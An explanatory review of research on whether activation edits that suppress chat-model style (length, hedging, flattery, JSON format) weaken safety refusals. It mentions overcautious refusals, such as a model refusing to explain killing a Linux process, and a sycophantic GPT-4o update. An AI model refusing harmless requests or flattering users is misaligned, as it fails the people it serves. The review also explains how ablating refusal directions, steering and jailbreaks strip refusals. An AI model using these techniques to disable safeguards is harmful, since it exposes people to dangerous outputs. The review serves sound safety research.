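# Do safety refusals survive when a language model's stylistic habits are suppressed by activation editing?

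## What does a style edit change, and what should it leave alone?

Activation editing alters a language model's behaviour without retraining it. A developer changes the numbers the model computes as it processes text (its activations), or the weights that produce them. One use is to suppress the stylistic habits of chat models, which tend to write long answers, hedge with words such as "probably", add disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, and flatter the user. The same models also refuse harmful requests, and developers want to keep those refusals. Both behaviours depend on the same weights and activations, so an edit aimed at one may disturb the other.

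In an invented example of what a developer would hope for, one user asks how to kill a frozen process on Linux, and another asks for an e-mail that will trick bank customers into handing over their passwords. Before the edit, the model answers the Linux question in four paragraphs, with a definition of a process, two commands, a warning about unsaved work and an offer of further help. It refuses the second request at similar length, apologizing, explaining the harm phishing does and suggesting the user read about how to spot it. After the developer edits the model for brevity, the Linux answer shrinks to "Find its number with ps, then run kill and that number," and the refusal shrinks to "I can't help with that." Refusals would be "intact" if the edit shortened the model's answers like this without changing its decisions to help or refuse.

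The edit could fail in two ways. The model might now write a short version of the phishing e-mail, or it might refuse the Linux question too. Such a refusal has a precedent. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an exchange in which an early chat model declined to explain how to kill a Linux process, saying it is wrong to harm processes "or any other living being".

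### Where the habits and the refusals come from

The textbook's subject, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is the training stage that does most to shape a chat model's manner. Developers start from a model that can already follow instructions. They collect people's choices between alternative answers to the same prompt and train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. Then they adjust the language model so that its answers earn higher scores from the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting point. In the standard form, the reward model assigns a number R(x, y) to answer y for prompt x, and the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

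exp R(x, y₁) / [exp R(x, y₁) + exp R(x, y₂)]

During training, each answer gets a single score that depends on its length, warmth, formatting and accuracy, and on whether it refuses. Training reinforces whatever raises that score.

Lambert describes this stage as largely a matter of style. A model fresh from pretraining continues a question with more internet text, while a model that has been through RLHF and the related stages answers it in a tidy, friendly paragraph. Safety was among the early applications of RLHF, and refusals come partly from RLHF and partly from supervised training (Li and Kasneci, 2026, *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*). Lambert lists hedging, sycophancy, over-apologising and needless refusals as signs of over-optimisation in early chat models, in which training kept raising the reward score after it had stopped tracking quality. He also warns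 against attributing a product's refusals to RLHF alone, because they also depend on the developer's guidelines for the training data, the system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation) and any separate filters that intercept requests. An experiment on a bare open-weight model leaves those filters out.

According to Lambert, models write long answers because people comparing two answers quickly often find the longer one more thorough or trustworthy, and the model learns their average preference, which individual users may not share. Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026) note in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* that excess length takes effort to read and costs money where providers charge by the token (a word or piece of a word). They gave 76 models more than 300 prompts that call for a short reply and measured how many characters each model wrote beyond a baseline. The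 median excess differed between models by an order of magnitude. Flattery has caused worse problems than length. Lambert cites a GPT-4o update of April 2025, after which the model congratulated a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet.

### Does length still pay?

The best-known evidence on length, from the 2023 paper *A Long Way to Go*, is now dated. Singhal, Xu and colleagues ran RLHF on Llama-7B models with three sets of preference data. On one of them, WebGPT, which holds long answers to open questions, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. They then compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the gain in reward remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on a conversational dataset and 53% on technical questions. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model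 beat its starting point in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for ordinary RLHF. Language models judged those comparisons, and Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that such judges may favour longer answers.

Reward models have changed since. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school mathematics problems, where an answer can be lengthened without changing whether it is correct. Each problem had a wrong answer, a concise right answer (171 words on average) and a verbose right answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should score the right answer above the wrong one equally often at either length. An older model built on DeBERTa showed the familiar bias towards verbose answers. Several newer ones showed the opposite bias and sometimes scored a concise wrong answer above a verbose right one. Their developers had curated the training data to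 remove the bias towards length, and seem to have overcorrected.

So the claim that reward models score longer answers higher is out of date, though a weaker version holds on open-ended prompts. One of the overcorrected models still gave rewards that correlated with length at 0.27 on a general benchmark. *PIKA* (2025), a paper on synthetic training data, reports a similar correlation of 0.31 over 5,000 prompts with five candidate answers each. The preferred answer was the longest of the five for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. Some of this correlation may be justified, since a longer answer to an open question can be better. Researchers now track other surface features as well. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) adds counts of paragraphs, exclamation marks and bold text.

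Hedging is unusual because reward models penalize it. Fein and colleagues gave five reward models the same wrong answer with and without an opening admission of doubt, and all five scored the version without it higher. When the right answer carried the admission, the models' accuracy in picking it fell by an average of 22.6%. If reward models like these shaped a chat model, its hedges probably came from elsewhere, such as the instruction data or the developer's guidelines, or from medical and legal prompts that are unlike quiz questions. Agreement with the user does earn reward. On questions that the reward models could answer correctly unaided, they gave the higher score to a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

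A developer who wants shorter answers could retrain the model with a penalty on length. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did this with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, subtracting from the reward in proportion to the number of tokens. Answers became shorter, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open factual questions. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change, so a developer who checked only length and multiple-choice scores would have missed these problems. Confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels in the runs without the penalty, which suggests that the penalty caused the problems.

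Asking for brevity in the system prompt is easier than editing activations, but the instruction takes up space in every conversation. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) ran long dialogues in a window of 8,192 tokens and discarded the oldest text when the window filled. Around turn 36, this removed the style instruction, and the model reverted to its usual style. Their edited model needed no instruction and kept its style throughout. A developer can also avoid the problem by exempting the system prompt from deletion.

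### What the edit does to the numbers

A transformer, the architecture behind most current chat models, keeps a running vector, typically thousands of numbers long, for each token. Each layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back to it. The running vector is called the residual stream, and h is its value at one layer and one token.

To edit a style, a developer needs to know which way the style points in that space. The usual method is to run the model on contrasting pairs and subtract. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, use multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that shows the trait and one that shows its opposite. They record the residual stream at the answer letter both times. With N pairs, the steering vector is the mean difference:

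v = (1/N) Σ [h(prompt, answer with the trait) − h(prompt, answer without it)]

For chat style, Xu and Sheng build the pairs from instructions. They run 10,000 harmless requests through the model twice, once alone and once with a system prompt that describes the style, and average the differences at the last token. Their prompt for concision sets a 50-word limit.

The subtraction works because both members of a pair share a topic, which cancels out. Any consistent difference between them stays in the vector, including unintended ones. Xu and Sheng's prompt for concision also tells the model never to apologise for brevity and to give a minimal complete solution when a task calls for something longer. A vector built from this prompt could carry a little of both instructions as well as brevity. This could affect refusals, since many begin with an apology.

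A developer can use the vector in three ways. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) compares the first two.

*Addition* replaces h with

h + αv

where α is the multiplier. If v points towards the trait, a positive α strengthens the trait and a negative α suppresses it. An edit for brevity can therefore add a "concise" vector or subtract a "verbose" one, and these need not be the same edit. Li and Kasneci add the vector at one chosen layer and at every token. The size of α means little by itself. They used a multiplier half as large for Qwen2.5-14B as for two smaller models when fitting their method, because activations at the edited layer were larger.

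*Directional ablation* first rescales v to length 1, giving a unit vector s, and then removes whatever part of h lies along it:

h − (h·s)s

Here h·s is the dot product, which measures how far h extends in the direction s.

The *weight edit* builds the ablation into the model permanently. If W is a matrix that writes into the residual stream, the developer replaces it with

W − s(sᵀW)

For any input x, the edit changes a matrix's output from Wx to Wx − s(s·Wx), which removes the part of Wx along s. If the developer edits every matrix that writes into the stream this way, including the token embeddings, nothing is ever written along s. This has the same effect as ablation at every layer, with no extra computation when the model runs. Xu and Sheng apply an adjustable version, W ± αs(sᵀW), to the output matrices of the transformer blocks and report that α between 1.1 and 1.4 works best. With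 the minus sign, α = 1 is exact ablation, while α = 1.2 reverses the part along s and leaves it at a fifth of its original size.

A toy stream with two numbers shows how addition and ablation differ. Let s = (0.6, 0.8) point towards wordiness, and take v = s. Two tokens have h = (2, 1) and h = (5, 0), so their values of h·s are 2 and 3. Addition with α = −1 lowers both values by 1, to 1 and 2, so the second token stays wordier than the first. Ablation sets both to 0. If a third token is already terse, with h·s = −1, addition makes it terser still, at −2, while ablation raises it to 0 and so makes it wordier, contrary to the purpose of the edit.

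That last case is a version of an objection that Marshall and colleagues raise against plain ablation. Ablation sets the component along s to zero, as though zero meant that the behaviour was off. But real activations are often far from zero, and a zero component along s may not match any state the model ordinarily enters. In their tests, ablation made one model, a recurrent network, produce strings of digits and word fragments. When they instead set the component to its average value on examples that lack the behaviour, the same model wrote coherent text again.

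Researchers compare two such directions using cosine similarity, the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. For safety, the important comparison is between a style vector and the refusal direction, which is the difference between a model's average activations on harmful requests and on harmless ones.

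The formulas contain no condition on what the user asked. Unless the developer adds one, the edit that shortens the Linux answer applies the same multiplier or projection to the request for the phishing e-mail.

### What counts as intact

Researchers measure the damage with two rates. The unsafe-answer rate is the share of harmful requests that receive an unsafe answer. Papers call it the attack success rate, even when the request is put plainly. The false refusal rate is the share of harmless requests that the model refuses. For both rates, another language model usually classifies the answers.

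An answer can be safe without being a refusal, so subtracting the unsafe-answer rate from 100% does not give the refusal rate. A model might respond to the phishing request with advice on spotting fraud, which is harmless but not an outright refusal. More awkwardly, a model that produces only gibberish after an edit also gives no unsafe answers. Li and colleagues account for this by having their judge label each answer safe, jailbroken or incomprehensible. Xu and Sheng's judge has only two labels and is told to count anything other than a harmful answer as safe, so it would label gibberish safe.

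The false refusal rate depends heavily on which harmless requests are tested. Li and Kasneci use 100 everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset and 250 prompts from XSTest, a set built to expose exaggerated refusals. The Linux question resembles the XSTest prompts because it is harmless but contains the word "kill". An edit could cause no new refusals on the everyday instructions and still cause many on XSTest.

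"Refusals survive" can then mean any of these:

- The edited model still refuses harmful requests that arrive undisguised.
- Jailbreaks, prompts written to make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse, succeed no more often than before.
- The model refuses harmless requests no more often than before.

A result on one kind of safety test is weak evidence about the others. Even an unedited model can respond very differently to direct requests and jailbreaks. Xu and Sheng found that the original Llama-2-7B-Chat gave unsafe answers to 2% of direct harmful requests and 92% of jailbreaks. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the figures were 5% and 25%. An edit could raise the older model's jailbreak figure by at most eight percentage points, so a jailbreak test can hardly detect damage to that model.

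Edits can also widen the gap between a model's safety on direct requests and its safety under jailbreaks. Li and colleagues steered six models towards traits such as self-awareness and openness, few of which count as styles here, and tested direct requests and two simple jailbreaks separately. The unsafe-answer rate typically changed by less than 15 points on direct requests, but under the jailbreaks it often rose by more than 30 for certain traits. Testing only direct requests would have badly underestimated the damage.

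The condition on harmless requests is there because a model could meet the other two by refusing everything, which would give it an unsafe-answer rate of zero but make it useless. Li and Kasneci point out that tightening safety tends to raise false refusals, since the model handles harmful and harmless prompts through partly shared internal representations. They therefore allow no increase in refusals of harmless prompts when they repair a steering vector.

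Each edited model is compared with the same model before the edit, which may already answer many unsafe requests. Li and Kasneci's unedited Qwen2.5-7B had an average unsafe-answer rate of 24.5% in their tests, most of which used jailbreaks. An edit that leaves that rate unchanged counts here as preserving the model's refusals.

The edit must also change the style. An edit with a multiplier of zero changes nothing and so passes every safety test perfectly, and a very weak edit nearly does. The two rates are therefore informative only alongside a measurement of how much shorter, plainer or less flattering the answers became. Li and Kasneci explicitly require the repaired vector to produce nearly the same distribution of words as the original one on prompts that bring out the target behaviour.

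## How could an edit aimed at style reach refusal?

A developer can build a vector for brevity from harmless prompts alone. If adding it still changes the model's refusals, the reason must lie in how the model represents refusal. Researchers have studied this representation since at least 2023, mostly by looking for directions in the residual stream that control refusal.

### One direction or several?

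In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a refusal direction by subtracting its average activations on harmless requests from its average activations on harmful ones. The models largely stopped refusing harmful requests when this direction was ablated, and refused harmless ones when it was added. With the direction added, for example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga can be "dangerous and potentially harmful".

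The direction can be used to cause or suppress refusal, but what it represents is uncertain. Arditi and colleagues describe their result as an existence proof and say that the direction might represent "harm" or "danger". It also seems to contain information unrelated to refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that ablating it lowered Gemma 2 2B's score on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions, from 55.8 to 47.8. They then optimised a different direction to control refusal without changing harmless answers, and ablating that one lowered the score only to 51.4. So when a style vector overlaps with the averaged direction, some of the overlap may be unrelated to refusal.

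Marshall and colleagues, whose objection to plain ablation came up earlier, add that a direction alone does not fix a scale. One also needs a point from which to measure. If d is the difference between the harmful and harmless averages, and h₀ is the harmless average, their account gives

refusal level = d · (h − h₀) / |d|²

An average harmless request scores 0 and an average harmful one scores 1. The score is an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The constant determines the score after ablation but doesn't affect how far addition moves a score. The fit is good but imperfect. On Llama 3 8B, Marshall and colleagues controlled refusal best by aiming for scores of −0.5 and 1.5 instead of 0 and 1. They suggest that the vector may be flawed or that ablation may not erase all the information about refusal.

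Refusal may also involve more than one direction. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for sets of perpendicular directions that control refusal both individually and in every positive combination. The combinations form a cone. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, and the larger Qwen models supported more dimensions than the smaller ones.

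Directions in a cone could still all act on one mechanism, so Wollschläger and colleagues devised a stricter test. They call two directions representationally independent if ablating either one leaves the other just as strongly present in the activations at every layer. They found several directions that passed this test and still controlled refusal, though each new one had a weaker effect. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together weakened refusal further, but ablating several averaged directions from different layers did not. This suggests that the independent directions act on different parts of the refusal mechanism. The researchers caution that they optimised all of them towards the same target answers, so they may have missed mechanisms that differ more. They also report that Pan and colleagues (2025), who studied how safety training shifts a model's representations,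 found multiple independent refusal directions.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal, including those made because a request is unsafe, because it is unclear or because the model lacks an ability. Each kind has its own direction, and the safety-related directions resemble one another more than they resemble the rest. Yet adding any of the 11 directions has much the same effect, making the model refuse more harmful requests but also more harmless ones. The paper explains this with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many simpler features. Some features are common to all the kinds of refusal, while others belong to one kind and shape how the model words it. A style edit that reached only the wording features could change how a refusal sounds without changing the decision, but one that reached the common features would change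 the decision.

### Registering harm and declining to help

Before a model refuses a request, its activations have to mark the request as harmful. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, traced these two steps to different tokens. A chat model's software inserts a few fixed template tokens after the user's text to close the request and open the model's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last template token in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

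The informative cases were harmful requests that the model answered and harmless ones that it refused. At the end of the request, the activations for these cases mostly resembled those for other requests of the same kind, harmful or harmless. At the end of the template, they resembled those for other requests that got the same response, an answer or a refusal. Leaving out the template tokens also lowered refusal rates on plainly harmful requests, from 96% to 58.9% for Llama-3-8B and by about 15 and 17 percentage points for the other two models.

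An experiment by Zhao and colleagues supports the separation between the harmfulness and refusal directions. They gave the model harmless requests, such as how to kill the lights in a room, and then asked it whether the requests could cause harm. Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the model towards answering "Yes". When they added the refusal direction, the model still answered "No", which is both the right answer and a typical way to begin a refusal.

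A steering vector added at every token is applied at both places. It could leave the harm signal intact and still weaken the refusal that normally follows. Zhao and colleagues report that some jailbreaks do this. A developer who checked only whether the edited model could still classify requests as harmful would then miss the weakened refusal.

The separation also complicates comparisons between papers, because not all papers define "refusal direction" the same way. Arditi and colleagues sort prompts by whether they are harmful. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026), a study of multiple-choice questions, sorts them by whether the model refused. The two methods group prompts the same way only if the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless one. A style vector could therefore have a different cosine similarity with each method's direction.

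### How training shapes the direction

Refusals on subjects as different as fraud and weapons share a direction partly because of how they begin, according to *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026). Safety training pairs many harmful requests with refusals, a large share of which open with the same words, such as "I'm sorry". Each example pushes the activations towards producing its opening token, so examples with identical openings push them in the same direction.

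Labunets measures this with the stable rank, which estimates how many directions a set of vectors effectively spreads over. For the opening tokens in a training set, it has a simple form:

stable rank = 1 / (share of refusals that begin with the most common token)

The value is 1 if every refusal begins with "I" and 16 if sixteen openings are equally common. In the model under study, OLMo-2-0425-1B-Instruct, the activations that distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones had stable ranks of only about 1 to 3.

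Labunets tested whether varied openings make a difference by training copies of the model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions. Each copy learned refusals with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different opening tokens. Labunets compared the copies at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the time. Copies with more varied openings had activations with a higher stable rank and lost less refusal when Labunets ablated a single direction.

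The evidence comes from one small model, in which the main axis of the training updates only partly matched the refusal direction. Their average absolute cosine similarity was 0.56 in the layer where Labunets estimated that direction. If the account holds more widely, the refusal direction partly encodes a habit of phrasing. A vector that suppresses apologies could then overlap with it because the model learned to refuse by apologising.

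### Overlap between the style vector and refusal

*Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) offers a simple model of how adding a vector can weaken refusal. Suppose a language model refuses whenever its activation extends far enough along some direction. If the added vector overlaps with that direction, it changes that extent by a fixed amount, and a large enough decrease stops the model from refusing a harmful request.

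An invented example puts numbers on this. Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. A developer adds a "concise" vector v of length 10 with a multiplier of 1.5, and v has a cosine of −0.2 with r. The component of every activation along r changes by

1.5 × 10 × (−0.2) = −3

Suppose the model refuses when this component is above 4, and the edit lowers it by 3. A plainly worded harmful request starts at 8 and falls to 5, so the model still refuses. A jailbroken version of the same request starts at 6, because the jailbreak has already weakened the refusal signal, and falls to 3, so the model answers. A test with only plain requests would show no damage. This would fit the larger changes that Li and colleagues found under jailbreaks.

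With a cosine of +0.2, the component would rise by 3 instead. The model would be more likely to refuse the jailbroken request, but the component for a harmless request that sounds alarming, such as the question about killing a Linux process, might rise from 2 to 5 and trigger a refusal. Li and colleagues found that their vectors for sycophancy and self-awareness had negative cosines with refusal, while those for opposing LGBTQ rights and for coordinating with AI had positive ones. In five of their six models, the cosine closely predicted how steering changed the unsafe-answer rate. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also sharply raised false refusals in the Qwen models.

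Whether an edit raises or lowers refusal depends on the sign of the multiplier as well as the sign of the cosine. A developer who wants less flattery subtracts the sycophancy vector. That vector points away from refusal, so by this arithmetic, subtracting it should make the model refuse more.

A cosine of −0.2 is large for a space with thousands of dimensions. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine with a magnitude of about 0.016. But activations are not spread evenly through the space, so real vectors can overlap more than random ones without sharing any meaning. The threshold is also a simplification. A real model has several refusal directions and usually some randomness in its choice of words, so its refusal rate would fall gradually as the component decreased.

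### How ablation differs

Directional ablation has no multiplier. If s is the style direction, scaled to length 1, ablating it changes the refusal component of h by

−(h·s)(s·r)

The last factor is the cosine between the style direction and the refusal direction. The other factor, h·s, depends on the prompt, so ablation can affect two requests differently even when their refusal components are equal.

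The simplest case is an activation h that lies wholly along r. If h has length a and the cosine between r and s is c, then h·s = ac, so ablation removes ac² from the refusal component and leaves a fraction 1 − c² of it. That fraction is 96% for a cosine of 0.2 and 51% for a cosine of 0.7. The sign of the cosine makes no difference because c is squared. The table shows the results for the two invented requests, with the same threshold of 4.

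| Edit | Plain harmful request | Jailbroken request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8, refuses | 6, refuses |
| Addition, cosine −0.2 | 5, refuses | 3, answers |
| Ablation, cosine 0.2 or −0.2 | 7.68, refuses | 5.76, refuses |
| Ablation, cosine 0.7 or −0.7 | 4.08, refuses | 3.06, answers |

The comparison with addition makes ablation look safer than it is at a modest overlap, because no real activation lies wholly along the refusal direction. Activations also encode the topic, the language and the style of the answer to come, so h·s can be large for reasons unrelated to refusal. If s stands for wordiness, for example, a prompt that calls for a long answer might produce an activation with h·s = 15. At a cosine of −0.2, ablation then raises the refusal component by 3. For an activation with h·s = −15, it lowers the component by 3, as much as addition did.

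Marshall and colleagues warn that typical activations may sit far from zero along s. If they do, h·s can be nearly the same large number for every prompt, and ablation then acts much like addition, shifting the activations by roughly the same amount for every request. A developer can check for this by measuring the average and spread of h·s on ordinary prompts before applying the edit.

### Later layers can turn the push towards refusal

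In the addition example, the push has a length of 15, but its component along the refusal direction is only 3. The component at right angles to that direction is about 14.7. Later layers take the entire vector as input, and their calculations can convert some of the right-angle component into a change in refusal.

Suppose, in another invented case, that the style vector has a cosine of exactly zero with the refusal direction at the edited layer. A unit in a later layer takes as input a different component of the activation, which tracks cautionary wording, and adds its value to the refusal component whenever that value is positive. If the style edit lowers the cautionary-wording component from 3 to 1, the refusal component ends up 2 lower than it would be without the edit.

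Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction orthogonal to the usual one. When they ablated either direction on 128 harmful instructions, the other became weaker in the later layers. So even if two directions are orthogonal at one layer, editing one can still affect the other in later layers.

Both directions in that experiment controlled refusal, however, so they may influence each other more than a direction for length or tone would influence either. The pairs that passed the test of representational independence also show that interference can be avoided. Wollschläger and colleagues found these pairs by penalizing interference in their search, whereas an ordinary subtraction of averages includes no such penalty.

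Li and colleagues propose the same mechanism for one of their own results. When they removed the part of each steering vector that lay along the refusal direction, the vectors kept most of their effect on unsafe answers. They suggest that later layers may regenerate the missing component, or that the vectors overlap with other refusal directions. They did not test which explanation is right, and both could be.

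### The first few words

A style edit often changes how an answer begins. A concise answer skips the pleasantries, and an answer in JSON, a structured data format, normally starts with a bracket. These first few tokens also often determine whether the model refuses.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call this shallow safety alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. On 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and a Gemma model began with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. The researchers then supplied the opening words of a refusal for the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, which have had no safety training. The table gives the share of harmful instructions that received a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4.

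| Opening supplied | Llama-2-7B base | Gemma-7B base |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

A few words made a model without safety training look almost safe, because text that begins with a refusal usually goes on refusing. Safety training can therefore work by changing little besides the opening. Qi and colleagues compared the chat models' predictions with the base models' over the course of harmful answers and found the largest differences in the first few tokens. They attribute this to reinforcement learning, which scores answers that the model itself produces. Once these nearly always open with a refusal, there are few chances to penalise a harmful answer already in progress. When the researchers supplied the start of a harmful answer to the chat models, the rate of harmful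 answers rose from near zero to over 50%.

For the base models, the opening "I am unable", which contains no apology, worked better than "I apologize" alone. A style edit that removes the apology but keeps the statement of inability may therefore do little harm to refusals. These models had no safety training, though, and a chat model that learned to refuse by apologising might depend more on the apology.

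A small change in how often a model opens with a refusal can greatly change how often it gives unsafe answers. The chance of an unsafe answer is roughly the chance that the model doesn't open with a refusal, multiplied by the chance that it then answers unsafely. As an invented example, suppose a model opens with a refusal for 95% of harmful requests and gives an unsafe answer to half of the rest. Its unsafe-answer rate is 2.5%. If a style edit reduces refusing openings to 70%, the rate rises to 15%, even though the edit hasn't changed how the model continues after its opening.

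Xiong and colleagues looked for such a shift in models steered with two vectors built from benign prompts, one that encourages compliance and one that encourages JSON output. The compliance vector was built by contrasting refusing and complying openings, so its effect on openings is unsurprising. The JSON vector is a better test of a style edit. With either vector, the gap between the steered and unsteered models' predictions was widest in the first few tokens and then levelled off. The size of the gap doesn't indicate whether the change favours helping or refusing, but in sample outputs the JSON-steered model opens with JSON where the original model refused.

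Xiong and colleagues also argue that steering makes the model represent harmful prompts as harmless. They used t-SNE to project activations from a late layer onto two dimensions, then drew a line between harmful and harmless prompts. After steering with either vector, about 60% of the harmful prompts were on the harmless side. This is weak evidence because t-SNE distorts distances, so a prompt can cross the line in the projection without crossing a similar boundary in the full space.

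*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* claims that models refuse less when they must answer hazardous questions with a single letter. Such an answer leaves no room for "I cannot". An activation edit that imposes a format could have the same effect without any instruction in the prompt.

More recent work qualifies the claim that safety ends after a few tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's activations still contain a signal of harm deep into a harmful answer, and that this signal becomes clearer as the answer goes on. The model does not ordinarily act on it. The signal is hard to detect in the answer's own tokens but shows up when researchers insert the template tokens that normally open the model's turn, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that those tokens matter for refusal.

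Training also affects how far into an answer the protection extends. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares staged safety training with standard direct preference optimisation, which trains on people's choices without a separate reward model. Staged training suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 of an answer 2.7 times as strongly as the standard method, averaged over three models. A model trained in stages might recover from an altered opening that would lead an older model, such as Llama-2, into a harmful answer.

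### Activations outside the normal range

An edit can also disturb refusal just by being too large. During training, each layer learns to process the activations that earlier layers produce. A large edit can create activations unlike any of these, and the later layers, including the parts that produce refusals, may then respond unpredictably.

Ablation carries this risk even though it has no multiplier to set too high. Suppose that in a hypothetical model, the component along a style direction averages 12 on ordinary prompts and rarely varies by more than 4. Ablation sets the component to zero, far outside its usual range. Setting it instead to the average for concise answers, perhaps 9, would keep it within that range and still shorten the answers.

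The clearest case of displacement so far is the recurrent network that produced strings of digits after Marshall and colleagues ablated its refusal direction. Its activations showed that ablation was a much stronger intervention in that model than in Llama 2. Their own method, which sets the component to a typical value, worked best in layers near the middle. In a badly chosen layer, it either did nothing or made the model write nonsense. Because they were editing refusal itself, their results show that displacement can ruin a model's output, but don't show how often a style edit would damage refusals in a model that still writes fluently.

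A developer needs to test both adding and subtracting the vector to tell overlap from displacement. If overlap is the cause, a vector that weakens refusals when added should strengthen them when subtracted. If the edit is pushing activations out of their normal range, refusals should become less reliable in both cases.

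## Do edits to length, tone and format weaken refusals?

Edits to length, tone and format have affected refusals differently in three studies. Xu and Sheng edited the weights of two Llama models to induce new styles, and the share of unsafe answers rose by two percentage points at most. Li and Kasneci added a conciseness vector to Qwen2.5-7B, and the share of unsafe answers rose by eight points on average and by 26 under one jailbreak. Xiong and colleagues steered three models towards JSON output, and all three then refused fewer harmful requests.

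### Styles edited into the weights

Xu and Sheng's main tests cover eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, poetic, rap, Chinese and French. For each style, they amplified its direction in the output matrices of the transformer blocks. By GPT-4o's scoring, 95% of the edited Llama-3-8B's answers to harmless questions showed the intended style, while answer quality fell from 7.89 to 7.13 out of 10.

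They tested safety with JailbreakBench, a public set of harmful requests, which they gave to the models both directly and as jailbreaks. For comparison, they ran the same tests on models with the refusal direction removed. The table shows how often the models gave unsafe answers.

| Model | Edit | Direct requests | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | None | 2% | 92% |
| | Styles | 4% | 91% |
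| | Refusal direction removed | 53% | 96% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 5% | 25% |
| | Styles | 7% | 25% |
| | Refusal direction removed | 84% | 90% |

Removing the refusal direction indicates how large an increase in compliance the tests could detect. On Llama-3, it raised the compliance rate under jailbreaks from 25% to 90%, while the style edits caused no increase. The Llama-2 test is less sensitive because the compliance rate was already high, and even removing the refusal direction added only four percentage points.

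Xu and Sheng report each figure for the style edits only as an average over all the styles, which can hide a style that weakens refusals. If seven styles left Llama-3's rate on direct requests at 5% and the eighth raised it to 21%, the average would still be only 7%. The set also contains opposites, such as concise and verbose. If shortening answers weakened refusals and lengthening them strengthened refusals, the two effects would partly cancel out in the average, so a developer who wants only shorter answers can't rely on it.

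It is unclear which styles the average covers. Xu and Sheng also measured toxicity, using software that rates text from 0 to 1 for rudeness, insults and similar qualities. The style edits raised the score from 0.10 to 0.20 on Llama-2 and from 0.11 to 0.16 on Llama-3. Xu and Sheng attribute the rise mainly to styles such as pessimism, which is not one of the eight.

The toxicity scores are a poor guide to refusals, because a gloomy model can be rude while still refusing and a polite answer can contain dangerous instructions. When Xu and Sheng removed the refusal direction from Llama-3, its toxicity score fell to 0.06, even though it now gave unsafe answers to 84% of direct harmful requests.

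One result may suggest that the style edits affected something close to caution. Llama-3's score on TruthfulQA fell from 59.05 to 55.64, while its scores on six other benchmarks each fell by less than one point. Xu and Sheng think the edited model may be slightly more likely to make confident claims that it can't support. Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating the refusal direction also lowered TruthfulQA scores, so the style directions might overlap slightly with the refusal direction. The drop could also have another cause, since answering in rap may make a model less accurate.

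Xu and Sheng had GPT-4 choose which layer's direction to use for each style. Their printed instructions tell it to pick the layer at which the model refuses least, which suits removing refusals rather than changing style. If they used the same instructions for the styles, they would have favoured directions that weaken refusals, and the small rise in unsafe answers would be more reassuring than it looks.

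### Refusals lose the new style

When an edited model refused a harmful request, it often used one short, standard sentence with no trace of the new style. For example, a model edited to write verse might refuse in plain prose. Xu and Sheng suggest that the refusal signal is large enough to override the style.

The form of the edit suggests another explanation. Suppose a block is about to write an output whose component along the style direction s is a. The amplifying edit changes that component from

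a to (1 + α)a

The edit only multiplies what each block already writes along the style direction s. With α = 1.2, which is within the range that worked best, a component of 5 becomes 11 and a component of 0.5 becomes 1.1. If the blocks write little along s while the model is preparing a refusal, the edit adds little and the style disappears.

The same arithmetic limits the damage to refusals. If r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, the edit changes the refusal component of the block's output by

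αa(s·r)

If the cosine between s and r is −0.2, the change is −1.2 when a is 5 but only −0.12 when a is 0.5. Vector addition has no such limit, and in the earlier invented example it lowered the refusal component by 3 for every request, whatever the model was about to write. The comparison is rough because the weight edit acts at every block, and its effects can build up from one block to the next.

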